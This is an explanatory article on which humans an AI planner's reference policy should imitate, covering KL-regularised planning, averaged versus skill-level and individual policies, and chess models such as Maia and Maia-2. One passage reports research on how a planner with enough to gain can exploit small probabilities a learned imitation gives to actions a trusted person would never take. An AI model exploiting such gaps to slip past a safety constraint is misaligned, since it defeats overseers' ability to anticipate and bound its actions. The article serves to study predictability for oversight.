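# Which humans should an AI planner imitate? Average, skill-level and individual reference policies

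## What is a human reference policy, and what does a planner do with it?

A human reference policy is a model of how people act in some activity, such as chess or driving. In human-regularised planning, an AI planner looks for actions that lead to good results, but is penalised for straying from the behaviour that the model describes. One hope is that this will make the planner's actions easier to anticipate for an overseer, the person who watches the system and must foresee, judge or stop its actions. A beginner and a grandmaster play different chess, though, and even two players of equal strength can have quite different habits, so someone has to decide whose behaviour the model should describe.

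A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. People have policies in this sense too. For example, a chess player who would exchange pieces in a certain position eight times out of ten has a policy that gives the exchange a probability of 0.80. Researchers can't observe a person's policy directly, so they estimate it by imitation learning, which fits a model to records of what people did. In the usual version, behavioural cloning, a neural network takes in the situation and outputs a probability for every action. Training adjusts the network to give the recorded human actions as much probability as possible. The trained network serves as the reference policy, written τ (some papers call it the anchor policy).

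### Why hold a planner to human behaviour?

Some of the strongest game-playing systems never learned from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against copies of itself. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that people find the play of such programs hard to understand even when they can query the program's analysis. Engines that rely on conventional search don't play much more like people. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), versions of the chess engine Stockfish at 15 search depths chose the human player's move only 33% to 41% of the time. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) still describes the behaviour of top engines as opaque even to experts.

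When one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads in principle to a strategy that does not lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. Self-play has no such guarantee when players need to cooperate. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that a complex task may allow any number of conventions, of which people use only a few. For example, an agent that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

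Driving is a more practical example of the problem. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. That reward does not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side. In tests among recorded human traffic, a car trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for a car also penalized for departing from a reference policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. The recorded cars could not react to the trained car, so the rates could differ with live drivers.

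However, holding a planner to human behaviour can make it weaker, because the best available action may be one that no person would have chosen. People can also learn from such actions, so the human standard changes over time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, describes Move 37, a famous unconventional move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. It also cites work by Shin and colleagues in which human players improved after such programs broke with traditional strategy.

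### Measuring surprise and distance

Suppose Ann and Ben are chess players and a position offers three moves: exchange, attack and wait. Ann plays them with probabilities 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, and Ben with probabilities 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15.

If a forecaster gave probability p to the move that was played, the surprise is log(1/p). With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a move given probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and a move given probability 1/16 has a surprise of 4 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The forecaster's log loss is the average surprise over many moves. Even someone who knows Ann's policy exactly has a log loss of 0.88 bits in this position, because Ann does not always play the same move. Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, here 2 to the power 0.88, or about 1.8. It is the number of equally likely moves that would be just as hard to guess.

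Now let the forecaster expect Ben's policy while Ann is at the board. The log loss rises to 3.88 bits and the perplexity to almost 15. The extra 3 bits are the KL divergence of Ann's policy from Ben's. For two distributions p and q over the same actions, the definition is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ).

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and infinite if something has positive probability under p but zero probability under q. Swapping p and q usually changes the divergence, but it doesn't here because Ann's and Ben's distributions mirror each other.

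### The objective and its solution

Let Q(a) be the planner's estimate of how good action a is, for example the expected result of the game after that move. Let π be the plan, which is itself a policy. Human-regularised planning, in the form that Jacob and colleagues and Bakhtin and colleagues use, picks the π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ).

The sum is the expected value of the plan. The penalty weight λ sets how much value the planner must gain to justify a given departure from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, explains how developers of language models use the same kind of penalty, with an earlier version of the model as the reference.

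The best plan has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Writing out the divergence gives

J(π) = Σ π(a) · [ Q(a) + λ log τ(a) − λ log π(a) ].

The first two terms in the bracket equal λ times the logarithm of τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ). Those products do not add up to 1, so divide each by their total, Z, and call the resulting policy π*. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

J(π) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

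The first part does not depend on the plan. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*. The best plan is therefore

π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

and no other plan does as well. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) takes this route to the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches it with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the reference by the reward. There is also a Bayesian reading, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out: the reference is the prior belief, the exponentiated value is the evidence, and the plan is the updated belief.

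In the position with three moves, suppose the exchange is worth 0, the attack 1 and waiting 0.5, and λ is 1. The multipliers exp(Q/λ) are then 1, 2.72 and 1.65. With Ann as the reference, the products are 0.80, 0.136 and 0.247, and dividing by their total, 1.183, gives a plan of about (0.68, 0.11, 0.21). With Ben as the reference, the products are 0.05, 2.175 and 0.247, and the plan is about (0.02, 0.88, 0.10). The position, the values and the penalty weight are the same in both calculations, so changing the reference is enough to switch the planner from mostly exchanging to mostly attacking.

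Why does the Ann-based planner attack so seldom, when it rates the attack as the best move? Under the formula, the relative odds of two actions are

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( τ(a) / τ(b) ) · exp( (Q(a) − Q(b)) / λ ).

Ann exchanges 16 times as often as she attacks. For the plan to make the two equally likely, the attack would have to be worth λ·log 16, or about 2.8, more than the exchange, but it is worth 1 more. Each tenfold drop in an action's reference probability raises the required value by another 2.3λ. An action with a reference probability of exactly zero also has zero probability in the plan, whatever its value.

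Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, see this as attractive for safety because a disaster that is very unlikely under the reference remains very unlikely under the plan. But they point out that the reference is normally a learned imitation of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious imitation cannot rule out actions the person would never take, so it gives them a small probability, and a planner with enough to gain can exploit that. In the extreme case, a planner copies the imitation exactly and incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the real person is infinite because it might take an action that the person has zero probability of taking.

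### What the penalty weight changes

When λ is very large, every multiplier exp(Q/λ) is close to 1, and the plan closely matches the reference. As λ shrinks towards zero, differences in value outweigh the reference probabilities, and the planner takes the highest-value action to which the reference gives any probability. The table gives the probabilities of exchange, attack and wait in the example.

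| Penalty weight λ | Plan with Ann as reference | Plan with Ben as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79, 0.05, 0.16 | 0.05, 0.81, 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.68, 0.11, 0.21 | 0.02, 0.88, 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.51, 0.23, 0.26 | 0.01, 0.93, 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |

At λ = 0.1, it hardly matters whether the reference was Ann or Ben. The choice of person matters most when the penalty is strong or the actions are close in value. If two actions have the same value, the odds formula keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as in the reference for any λ above zero. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, demonstrated a related effect in five small games, each with a family of equally good equilibrium strategies. Starting the reference at a chosen member of the family steered self-play to that member, with an average error of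 0.007 in the probability that identified it. In one game, the steering fell short near the edge of the family. This effect matters particularly for cooperation, where many conventions may work equally well and the reference can determine which one the planner adopts.

Working systems modify this formula. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at once, the value of an order depends on what the others do. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation over many rounds, setting π(a) in proportion to exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)), where Q(a) is the average reward that the action would have earned so far and κ shrinks over the rounds. When κ is zero, this is the formula above. The scale of λ also varies between systems because it has to match the units of Q. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) also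 multiplies the penalty by λ and the rest of the objective by 1 − λ, so values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable.

Some methods swap the two policies inside the divergence. Tree search, the standard planning method in Go programs and AlphaZero-style chess programs, approximately optimises an objective with KL(τ‖π), and Cornelisse and colleagues use that order for driving. The swapped penalty is large when the planner drops an action people take and small when it adds one they rarely take. With Ann as the reference and λ at 1, it yields a plan of about (0.63, 0.18, 0.19), with noticeably more attacking than before. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered less in their experiments than having some reasonable regularisation. The difference is larger for very rare actions, because the swapped penalty allows the planner to take actions that the reference never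 takes.

### Human-like is not the same as predictable

The penalty keeps a plan close to the reference. Whether an overseer can foresee the plan is a separate matter, and it depends on what that overseer expects. Call the overseer's forecast q. The overseer's average log loss is then

H(π) + KL(π‖q),

where H(π), the entropy of the plan, is the log loss of someone who knows the plan exactly. The reference τ does not appear in this expression. It affects predictability only through the plan it produces, and it helps most if the overseer happens to expect something like τ.

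Suppose an overseer expects Ann's policy in the three-move position. The overseer's forecasting loss is 1.29 bits a move for the plan that used Ann as its reference and 4.08 bits for the plan that used Ben. Yet the Ben-based plan is close to the behaviour of a real person, and an overseer who expected Ben's moves would forecast it with a loss of only 0.64 bits. Behaviour can also be predictable without resembling a person's. A program that always attacked would be very unlike Ann, but anyone who had learned its habit could forecast it without error.

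Research on robots that work beside people has long defined predictability from the observer's side. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a robot's behaviour is more predictable when the observer's mental model of it leaves fewer ways to complete the plan. Gong and Zhang's *Explicable Policy Search* goes further and puts the observer's expectations into the objective. Its planner maximises reward minus a weighted KL divergence, much as above, but the comparison is with what the observer expects the agent to do. One example, which uses no records of human flying, is a drone in a heavy wind that the observer doesn't know about. A smooth curve is the most efficient route, but a zigzag, despite its sharper turns, looks more like the straight flight the observer expects.

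Using a model of human behaviour to make a planner predictable assumes that the overseer expects the planner to act like the people in the model. An overseer might instead expect a chess program to play better than any person, or like other programs.

### Chess as a test bed

Most of the evidence on whose behaviour to model comes from chess. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give three reasons for using it. First, programs are far stronger than any person, so a model need not fail for lack of skill. Second, people's decisions are recorded along with the exact situation each was made in. Third, the players range from novices to world champions. The main data source is Lichess, a free website whose public archive holds all its standard rated games since January 2013, according to *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025).

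Each player on Lichess has a rating, which estimates strength from results against other players and changes after every game. Beating a much stronger opponent raises it more than beating a weaker one. Lichess calculates ratings with Glicko-2, a descendant of the older Elo system. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available points. Monroe and colleagues put the human range at roughly 500 to 3000. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's Lichess data, the mean rating was 1525, and a tenth of players were rated above 2000.

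The usual test of a model of human play is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. Researchers commonly leave out opening moves, which players may know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. Monroe and colleagues report the best figure so far, 57.1%, for their model Maia-3 on about 884,000 positions from fast games.

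Even a perfect model would not score 100%, because a person may choose different moves in the same position. In the example, it would match only 80% of Ann's moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) objects that the measure penalises this natural variation. The measure also considers only the model's top move. A model that gave Ann's three moves probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 would match as many of her moves as the perfect model, but its log loss would be 1.31 bits instead of 0.88. Log loss is more informative here because a planner uses all the probabilities in its reference. Some studies, including *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), report perplexity alongside accuracy.

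Researchers can use such data to build three kinds of reference policy. An average policy gives each action its mean probability across everyone in a population, and a model cloned from pooled records approximates one. *SPACeR* (2025) trains simulated cars against roughly this kind of reference, a model of the human driving distribution. Pooled records still come from particular drivers, though. Cornelisse and colleagues cloned only the path of the data-collecting car in each scene, because it is usually the best recorded. A skill-level policy describes people of one measured ability, like the models Jacob and colleagues used of chess players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900. An individual policy describes one person, like Ann's policy, Ben's policy, or the models Sogliuzzo and colleagues built of 16 historical world champions.

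## Does an average human policy describe any real person?

An average policy is easier to build than a skill-level or individual policy, because the developer doesn't need to know who made each decision. A network trained on equal amounts of play by Ann and Ben would learn to exchange and attack with probability 0.425 each, and wait with probability 0.15. Neither plays like that, since Ann mostly exchanges and Ben mostly attacks.

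### What pooled training converges on

Suppose a situation occurs many times in the records, and person i is the one deciding in a share w_i of those cases. Write p_i for that person's policy. A model that forecasts the probabilities q then has an average surprise of

L(q) = Σ_i w_i Σ_a p_i(a) · log( 1/q(a) ).

Adding up over people first turns this into

L(q) = Σ_a m(a) · log( 1/q(a) ), where m(a) = Σ_i w_i · p_i(a).

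The policy m is the arithmetic mean of everyone's policies. A model with policy q has expected log loss L(q) = H(m) + KL(m‖q), which is lowest only when q equals m, so training by log loss moves the model towards this mean. A real network only approximates it, because most chess positions beyond the opening occur once in the records and the network has to generalise from similar ones.

The second formula has no term for individual people, so a population of Anns and Bens gives the same training signal as one in which each person chooses between exchanging and attacking with equal probability. We can't tell from the finished model which population it was trained on.

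The weights w_i count decisions rather than people. If Ann reached the position three times as often as Ben, the average would shift to about (0.61, 0.24, 0.15). Someone who avoids a type of position has almost no weight there, so the group behind the average changes from one position to the next. Frequent players also count for more than occasional ones. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained a pooled model of Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football, on more than 800,000 players, the vast majority of whom had supplied five games or fewer. Developers can also change the weights on purpose. Most Lichess games come from the middle of the skill range, so Monroe and colleagues sorted theirs into 22 rating groups and resampled them so that each group was about equally represented.

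### The cost of expecting the average

Predicting either player's decisions from the average policy gives a log loss of 1.46 bits, compared with 0.88 bits when predicting from that player's own policy. Not knowing who is playing therefore adds about 0.58 bits per decision.

Statisticians call this quantity the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For any number of people,

JS = H(m) − Σ_i w_i · H(p_i) = Σ_i w_i · KL(p_i‖m).

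The first form is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individuals. The second is the mean KL divergence of the individuals from the average. JS is zero only when everyone has the same policy. For two equally weighted people, its maximum is 1 bit, reached when they never choose the same action. JS also measures how much information one action gives about who took it, which connects it to identifying players from their moves.

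Omi and colleagues compared their pooled models with versions that add a style vector, a short list of learned numbers, for each player. In chess, with 47,864 players, move-matching accuracy was 54.4% for the pooled model and 59.0% with style vectors. In Rocket League, with 2,000 players, the figures were 53.1% and 56.1%. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to individual style, because the personalised models also had extra parameters and training, and the Rocket League version trained further on the same group of players that supplied the test data.

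These gaps are far smaller than in the example, where the average policy's top choice would match 42.5% of moves and a perfect individual model would match 80%. Ann and Ben have unusually different habits, and averaging loses accuracy mainly where habits differ. In many chess positions, such as when a player can recapture a piece, nearly everyone chooses the same move, so averaging loses nothing.

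Omi and colleagues also merged the records of pairs of players and fitted one style vector to each merged set. Each fitted vector was close to the average of the two players' own vectors and unlike those of the general population. For one chess pair, they scored the moves of a model with an averaged vector on features such as danger to the king. The scores fell between those of the two players. The researchers describe a blend of two players as a human-like style that nobody has played before. However, a player with moderate habits and one who alternates between two extremes can have the same average scores.

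### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The arithmetic mean is not the only way to combine people. Suppose a planner incurs a separate penalty for its distance from each person, so that it maximises

Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ_i w_i · KL(π‖p_i).

Each divergence contains the same Σ π(a) log π(a), and the remaining parts combine into a weighted sum of the logarithms of the individual probabilities. That sum is the logarithm of a product. Define

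g(a) = Π_i p_i(a)^{w_i} / G,

where G is the total of the products over all actions. The penalties then add up to

Σ_i w_i · KL(π‖p_i) = KL(π‖g) − log G.

The last term does not depend on the plan, so penalising the plan's distance from each person separately is equivalent to a single penalty with g, the normalised geometric mean of their policies, as the reference. For Ann and Ben, the geometric mean is √(0.80 × 0.05) = 0.20 for the exchange, 0.20 for the attack and 0.15 for waiting. Dividing by their total of 0.55 gives probabilities of about 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27.

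Waiting gains probability in the geometric mean because both players find it moderately acceptable, while each rarely plays the other's favourite move. This can change which move is most probable. If both players waited a quarter of the time, and each played their own favourite with probability 0.70 and the other's with 0.05, the arithmetic mean would be (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), with waiting listed last. The geometric mean would be about (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), making waiting the most probable move even though it is neither player's first choice. An action that one person never takes has zero probability in the geometric mean, however popular it is with everyone else, whereas the arithmetic mean gives some probability to any action that at least one person takes.

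The table compares four possible references. The middle column shows the mean log loss from using each reference to predict the player's actions, when the player is equally likely to be Ann or Ben. The last column shows the plan at λ = 1, with the same action values as before.

| Reference | Exchange, attack, wait | Mean log loss (bits) | Resulting plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 2.38 | 0.68, 0.11, 0.21 |
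| Ben | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | 2.38 | 0.02, 0.88, 0.10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.425, 0.425, 0.15 | 1.46 | 0.23, 0.63, 0.14 |
| Geometric mean | 0.36, 0.36, 0.27 | 1.52 | 0.20, 0.55, 0.25 |

The arithmetic mean minimises L(q), so no other entry in the middle column could be lower than 1.46. This makes it suitable for one forecaster who faces many possible players. The geometric mean instead minimises the average extra surprise to forecasters who each expect a different person's policy, so it suits one player whom many forecasters are watching.

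The plan with the arithmetic mean as reference attacks more than half the time, whereas the midpoint of the Ann-based and Ben-based plans would attack half the time. Putting the average into the solution for π* gives a mixture of the individual plans, with each person's weight proportional to w_i · Z_i, where Z_i is the total that normalises that person's plan. Z_i is large for people whose habits already favour the actions that the planner rates highly, so the plan leans towards those people. Here Z_i is 1.18 for Ann and 2.47 for Ben, so the mixture is about one-third Ann's plan and two-thirds Ben's.

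### Consistency over time

Every action with positive probability in an average policy is one that some real person takes. A single move from the policy therefore need not look odd, but a sequence of moves can.

Over ten decisions like the one in the example, an agent that draws each move independently from the average policy exchanges every time with probability 0.425¹⁰, or about 0.0002. An agent that picks Ann or Ben at random at the start and then keeps to that person's policy exchanges every time with probability ½ × 0.80¹⁰ + ½ × 0.05¹⁰, or about 0.05. That is roughly 280 times as often, although the two agents have identical probabilities at any single decision considered alone.

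This matters in chess because plans take several moves. An agent that samples each move separately from the average policy might bring pieces towards the enemy king, as Ben would, and then exchange those same pieces on the next move, as Ann would. A human might play either move, but perhaps hardly anyone would play one after the other. A test that scores each position separately, such as move-matching accuracy, would miss this problem.

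One remedy is to give the model the earlier moves as well as the current position. If h is the record of moves so far, the best forecast under log loss becomes

q(a | h) = Σ_i P(i | h) · p_i(a),

where P(i | h) is the probability that person i is playing, given those moves. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to w_i times the probability of the moves under person i's policy. After one exchange, the odds are 16 to 1 that the player is Ann, and the forecast for the next decision moves from (0.425, 0.425, 0.15) to about (0.76, 0.09, 0.15). After two exchanges, the odds are 256 to 1 and the forecast is almost exactly Ann's policy. A wait reveals nothing, since both players wait equally often. Averaged over what the first move might be, the log loss at the second decision is 1.10 bits, compared with 1.46 without history.

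This works even if no one labels the players and the agent doesn't choose a person in advance. If the agent draws its moves from the history-aware forecast, the probability of ten exchanges is 0.425 × 0.756 × 0.797 and so on, which comes to 0.05, the same as for the agent that picked a person at the start.

### What history adds in chess models

Two groups have measured the effect of game history by testing models with and without it. The Maia models of McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg are neural networks trained on human games, one for each band of 100 rating points. Giving them the previous six moves by each player raised move-matching accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues tested a small version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters. It scored 54.0% with the current board alone and 55.4% with either seven or 31 earlier positions added.

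Both models already had information about the players' strength, Maia through its training data and Maia-3 through its inputs, so the benefit of history comes from something beyond a rating. Monroe and colleagues think that history probably helps by providing information about the player. They found that the improvement was largest in games between low-rated players, whose moves are more erratic, and shrank steadily as ratings rose. A rating is a rough summary of past results, and the last few moves may show that someone is playing above or below it today.

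But earlier moves also reveal plans. A player who has just moved two pieces towards the king will probably continue, whoever that player is. Monroe and colleagues give plans as a reason for including history. The lack of any improvement between seven and 31 positions fits this explanation, because evidence about identity should keep accumulating over a game, whereas a plan from 15 moves ago may be finished. This isn't conclusive, since a small network may fail to use the longer record. Some of the effect may also come from the rules, because the input to Maia-3 shows where the pieces stand but doesn't separately state whether a player may still castle, which depends on earlier moves. Neither experiment separates these causes, so the 1.4 and 3 points are better read as the value of context in general than as the value of knowing who is playing.

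When a planner uses a history-aware reference, the moves in the record are its own, and it chose them partly for their value. In the example, with the average as reference and λ at 1, the planner attacks with probability 0.63. An attack then counts as evidence that Ben is playing, which raises the probability of attacking at the next such decision to 0.86. The planner becomes more consistent, but its own preferences have helped determine which person it imitates.

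### Averages that fit nobody

Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel to see how many were average in ten body dimensions relevant to clothing. He counted a man as average in a dimension if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covers roughly the middle 25% to 30%. Of the men measured, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest circumference, and 143 of these had an average sleeve length too. Only six men were average in the first seven dimensions, and none were average in all ten.

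Much of this result follows from multiplying probabilities. If the ten measurements were unrelated, Daniels' counts for each one would give an expected 0.01 or so men who were average on all ten. Body measurements are correlated to some extent, which is why a few men stayed in the average range for as many measurements as they did, but none did so for all ten. A chess policy has far more than ten dimensions because it includes a set of probabilities for every position that might arise, so even a player with average habits in most positions is very unlikely to have them in all.

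Psychologists found a closer parallel to Ann and Ben in studies of learning. William Estes warned in 1956 that an averaged learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) re-examined experiments in which people learned a rule for sorting images into two categories. When they lined up the participants' records at the moment each one succeeded, accuracy jumped from about 56% to 97% between one block of six trials and the next. Simulations indicated that the jump was not a by-product of lining up the records. But different people make the jump at different times, so a curve averaged in the usual way climbs gradually. Halfway up, it would show an accuracy of about 77%, when half the group is still close to guessing and the other half has nearly mastered the task. Smith and Ell write that such a curve can show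 "what no participant was doing". Averaging can also change the mathematical form of the curve. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) reports that averaging exponential curves tends to produce a power function.

Relationships between variables can also differ between a group and the individuals in it. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) repeats an example about typing. Faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones because they have more practice, but each person makes more errors when typing faster. A model fitted to pooled data that did not identify the typists could learn that speed goes with accuracy, and anyone who sped up on that basis would make more mistakes. In six datasets of people measured repeatedly, Fisher and colleagues found that group and individual means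 agreed to some degree, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups.

### Why the average can still be the best forecast

The average can still be the best forecast even if it resembles no real person. When an overseer knows only which population a player comes from, the arithmetic mean of that population's policies has the lowest mean log loss of any single policy. In the example, guessing that the player is Ann instead of using the average would reduce the loss by 0.58 bits per decision if the guess was right and increase it by 2.42 bits if it was wrong.

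The guarantee is much stronger when the average uses history. An ideal history-aware average gives any sequence of moves at least w_i times the probability that person i's policy gives it. Its total surprise over a game of any length can therefore exceed that of someone who knew the player all along by at most log(1/w_i). For Ann and Ben that limit is 1 bit, whereas an average without history would lose 5.8 bits over ten decisions. For 47,864 equally weighted players, as many as Omi and colleagues modelled in chess, the limit is about 15.5 bits for the entire game. Real networks receive a limited stretch of history and use it imperfectly, so they will do worse.

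The guarantee applies to forecasting a stranger who comes from the population behind the average. Other purposes can call for a different summary of the same people. In Daniels's example, a doorway built for a man of average height would force taller men to stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% of the Air Force population through upright. Similarly, a planner that must avoid surprising any of several overseers has reason to prefer the geometric mean, although it is a slightly worse forecast of a random player.

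An overseer who knows some characteristic of the stranger can usually improve on the average of everyone by averaging only over people who share it, but choosing the characteristic is difficult. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* points out that an average may poorly describe most individuals when a distribution has two or three peaks, and that subgroups may not solve this because researchers often don't know what should define them. Dividing players by the colour of their pieces would not help separate Ann from Ben, and neither would dividing them by rating if the two are equally strong.

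## What changes when the reference is matched to a skill level?

Chess sites record players' ratings for every game, and these ratings separate beginners from masters, though not Ann from Ben if the two are equally strong. Weakening a strong engine until it wins about half its games against players rated 1100 may not produce a good reference policy for them, because the engine can win as often as they do without making the same moves. Chess sites have long built practice opponents this way. Lichess, for example, offers eight versions of its computer opponent, each with a different limit on how many moves ahead it searches.

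### Why weakened engines fail

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg checked this with nine test sets, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, each with roughly 500,000 positions. A good model of 1100-rated players should be most accurate on the 1100 set and get worse as ratings rise. But the depth-limited versions of Stockfish, even the weakest, matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. The version that searched 15 moves deep matched players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than players rated 1100. One of the strongest versions was the best at predicting even fairly weak players, although it played far better than they did.

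Limiting Stockfish's search depth changed its moves but didn't bring its play closer to that of weaker people. The versions with depths of 1 and 15 agreed in only 45% of positions. Accuracy at predicting the moves of 1900-rated players fell from 41.1% at depth 15 to 35.4% at depth 5, then rose to 39.1% at depth 1. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), the research team's own account, compares the weakened engine to ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise added. A depth limit is probably the wrong kind of handicap because it stops every line of play at about the same point, whereas a beginner may follow one tempting line for several moves and overlook a capture elsewhere on the board.

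Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, improves by playing against itself, so it can also be weakened by using a copy saved early in training. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight copies from different stages. The strongest matched human moves up to 46% of the time, more often than any version of Stockfish, but its accuracy hardly depended on the players' skill. One middling copy scored 40% on players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike. The weakest copies were slightly more accurate on weak players than on strong ones, but the weakest of all never got above about 26%. A network that has barely begun to learn chess evidently makes different mistakes from people.

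### One network for each level

The nine Maia models use the same general type of network as Leela but learn from human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained each one on 12 million games between players in the same rating band. Each network predicts the next human move from the position and recent moves, without searching ahead. Adding even a short search reduced accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

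Every Maia was most accurate near the rating band it was trained on. Maia 1100 peaked at 50.8%, on players in the 1200 band, and Maia 1900 at 52.9%, on players in the 1900 band. The peak was usually one band above the training band, probably because stronger players are easier to predict. The lowest score any Maia got within this range was 46%, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, and this equalled the best score of any Stockfish or Leela at any level.

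Weak players' blunders are also partly predictable. Maia Chess reports that when a player made a terrible mistake, Maia predicted that exact move about a quarter of the time, while a random guess among 20 legal moves would be right 5% of the time. In one position from the same account, White can push a pawn to b6, which attacks the queen but gives away most of White's advantage, or capture on a6, which is much stronger. The Maias for players rated 1100 to 1400 predict the push, and those for players rated 1500 to 1900 predict the capture.

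A planner with one of these models as its reference need not repeat the mistake. Suppose the 1100-level reference gave the push three times the probability of the capture. By the odds formula, the planner would choose the two equally often if it valued the capture at λ·log 3, or about 1.1λ, more than the push, and it would choose the capture more often if the difference were larger. If a reference for stronger players already favoured the capture, the planner would favour it even if it valued the two moves equally.

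### How much of human play depends on skill

Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions, although they are 800 rating points apart. Maias 200 points apart agreed 77% to 79% of the time. At least as measured by the models' first choices, most of what makes a move human-like is therefore common to players across this range, and the levels differ in a minority of positions.

The 65% may understate the overlap. Two networks can disagree because training left them with different errors, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did not train two networks on the same band to measure how often this happens. But two networks can also share a first choice and give it very different probabilities, which would matter to a planner.

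The difference in accuracy is much smaller than 35 points. On players rated 1100, Maia 1100 scored just over 50% and Maia 1900 scored 46%. The models can only differ in accuracy where they choose different moves, and in many of those positions the human played neither. If the models disagreed in 35% of all the positions tested for these players, the 4-point overall difference would mean that Maia 1100 predicted the human's move about 11 percentage points more often where they disagreed.

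Skill is also hard to recognise from the moves. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* trained a simple model of move sequences for each of seven rating groups, then assigned each test game to the group whose model gave it the highest probability. Using the first 16 half-moves (eight by each player), this method picked the right group 31.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. With up to 100 half-moves, accuracy fell to 26.8%. The models used only the last four half-moves and not the board position, so a better model could probably identify skill more accurately. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that players of different levels make many of the same moves.

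### Maia-2 and smooth changes in skill

Predictions from nine separate networks can change erratically as ratings rise. For example, in a position with checkmate available in one move, Maia 1100 found the mate but Maia 1700 missed it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. This network sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, to represent each category.

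The network first turns the board into a set of feature maps, which are the same whatever the ratings. It then combines them using attention, a mechanism that decides how much weight each piece of information gets. Each piece has a query, which represents what to look for, and a key, which represents what it offers. A closer match between a query and a key means more weight. Maia-2 adds the players' embeddings to the queries:

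Q* = Q + (e_player ⊕ e_opponent) · W,

where ⊕ joins the two lists end to end and W is a learned matrix. The same features can thus carry different weights for a beginner and an expert. When Tang and colleagues removed this mechanism and fed the ratings in more simply, average accuracy fell from 52.7% to 51.8%. Both versions knew the ratings, so the difference measures the benefit of this way of using them, rather than the benefit of knowing them at all.

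To test whether predictions changed coherently, the researchers raised the rating step by step and looked at the probability of the correct move. In Maia-2, that probability rose at every step in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maias. In the checkmate example, it climbed steadily from 0.22 at 1100 to 0.45 at 1900. Smoothness is useful in a reference policy because a small error in someone's estimated rating should not cause a sudden change in the plan. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and real groups of players need not improve steadily in every position.

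Using a single network also lets researchers change one player's rating and nothing else. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in up to 6%. Even added together, these are less than the 35% disagreement between Maia 1100 and Maia 1900. The 35% was measured on different positions, but the comparison suggests that some of the disagreement between the older models came from training them separately.

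The table gives Tang and colleagues' move-matching accuracy for three of the original Maias and Maia-2, in per cent.

| Players' rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.5 | 50.8 | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| 1600 to 1999 | 49.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| 2000 and above | 45.9 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 53.9 |

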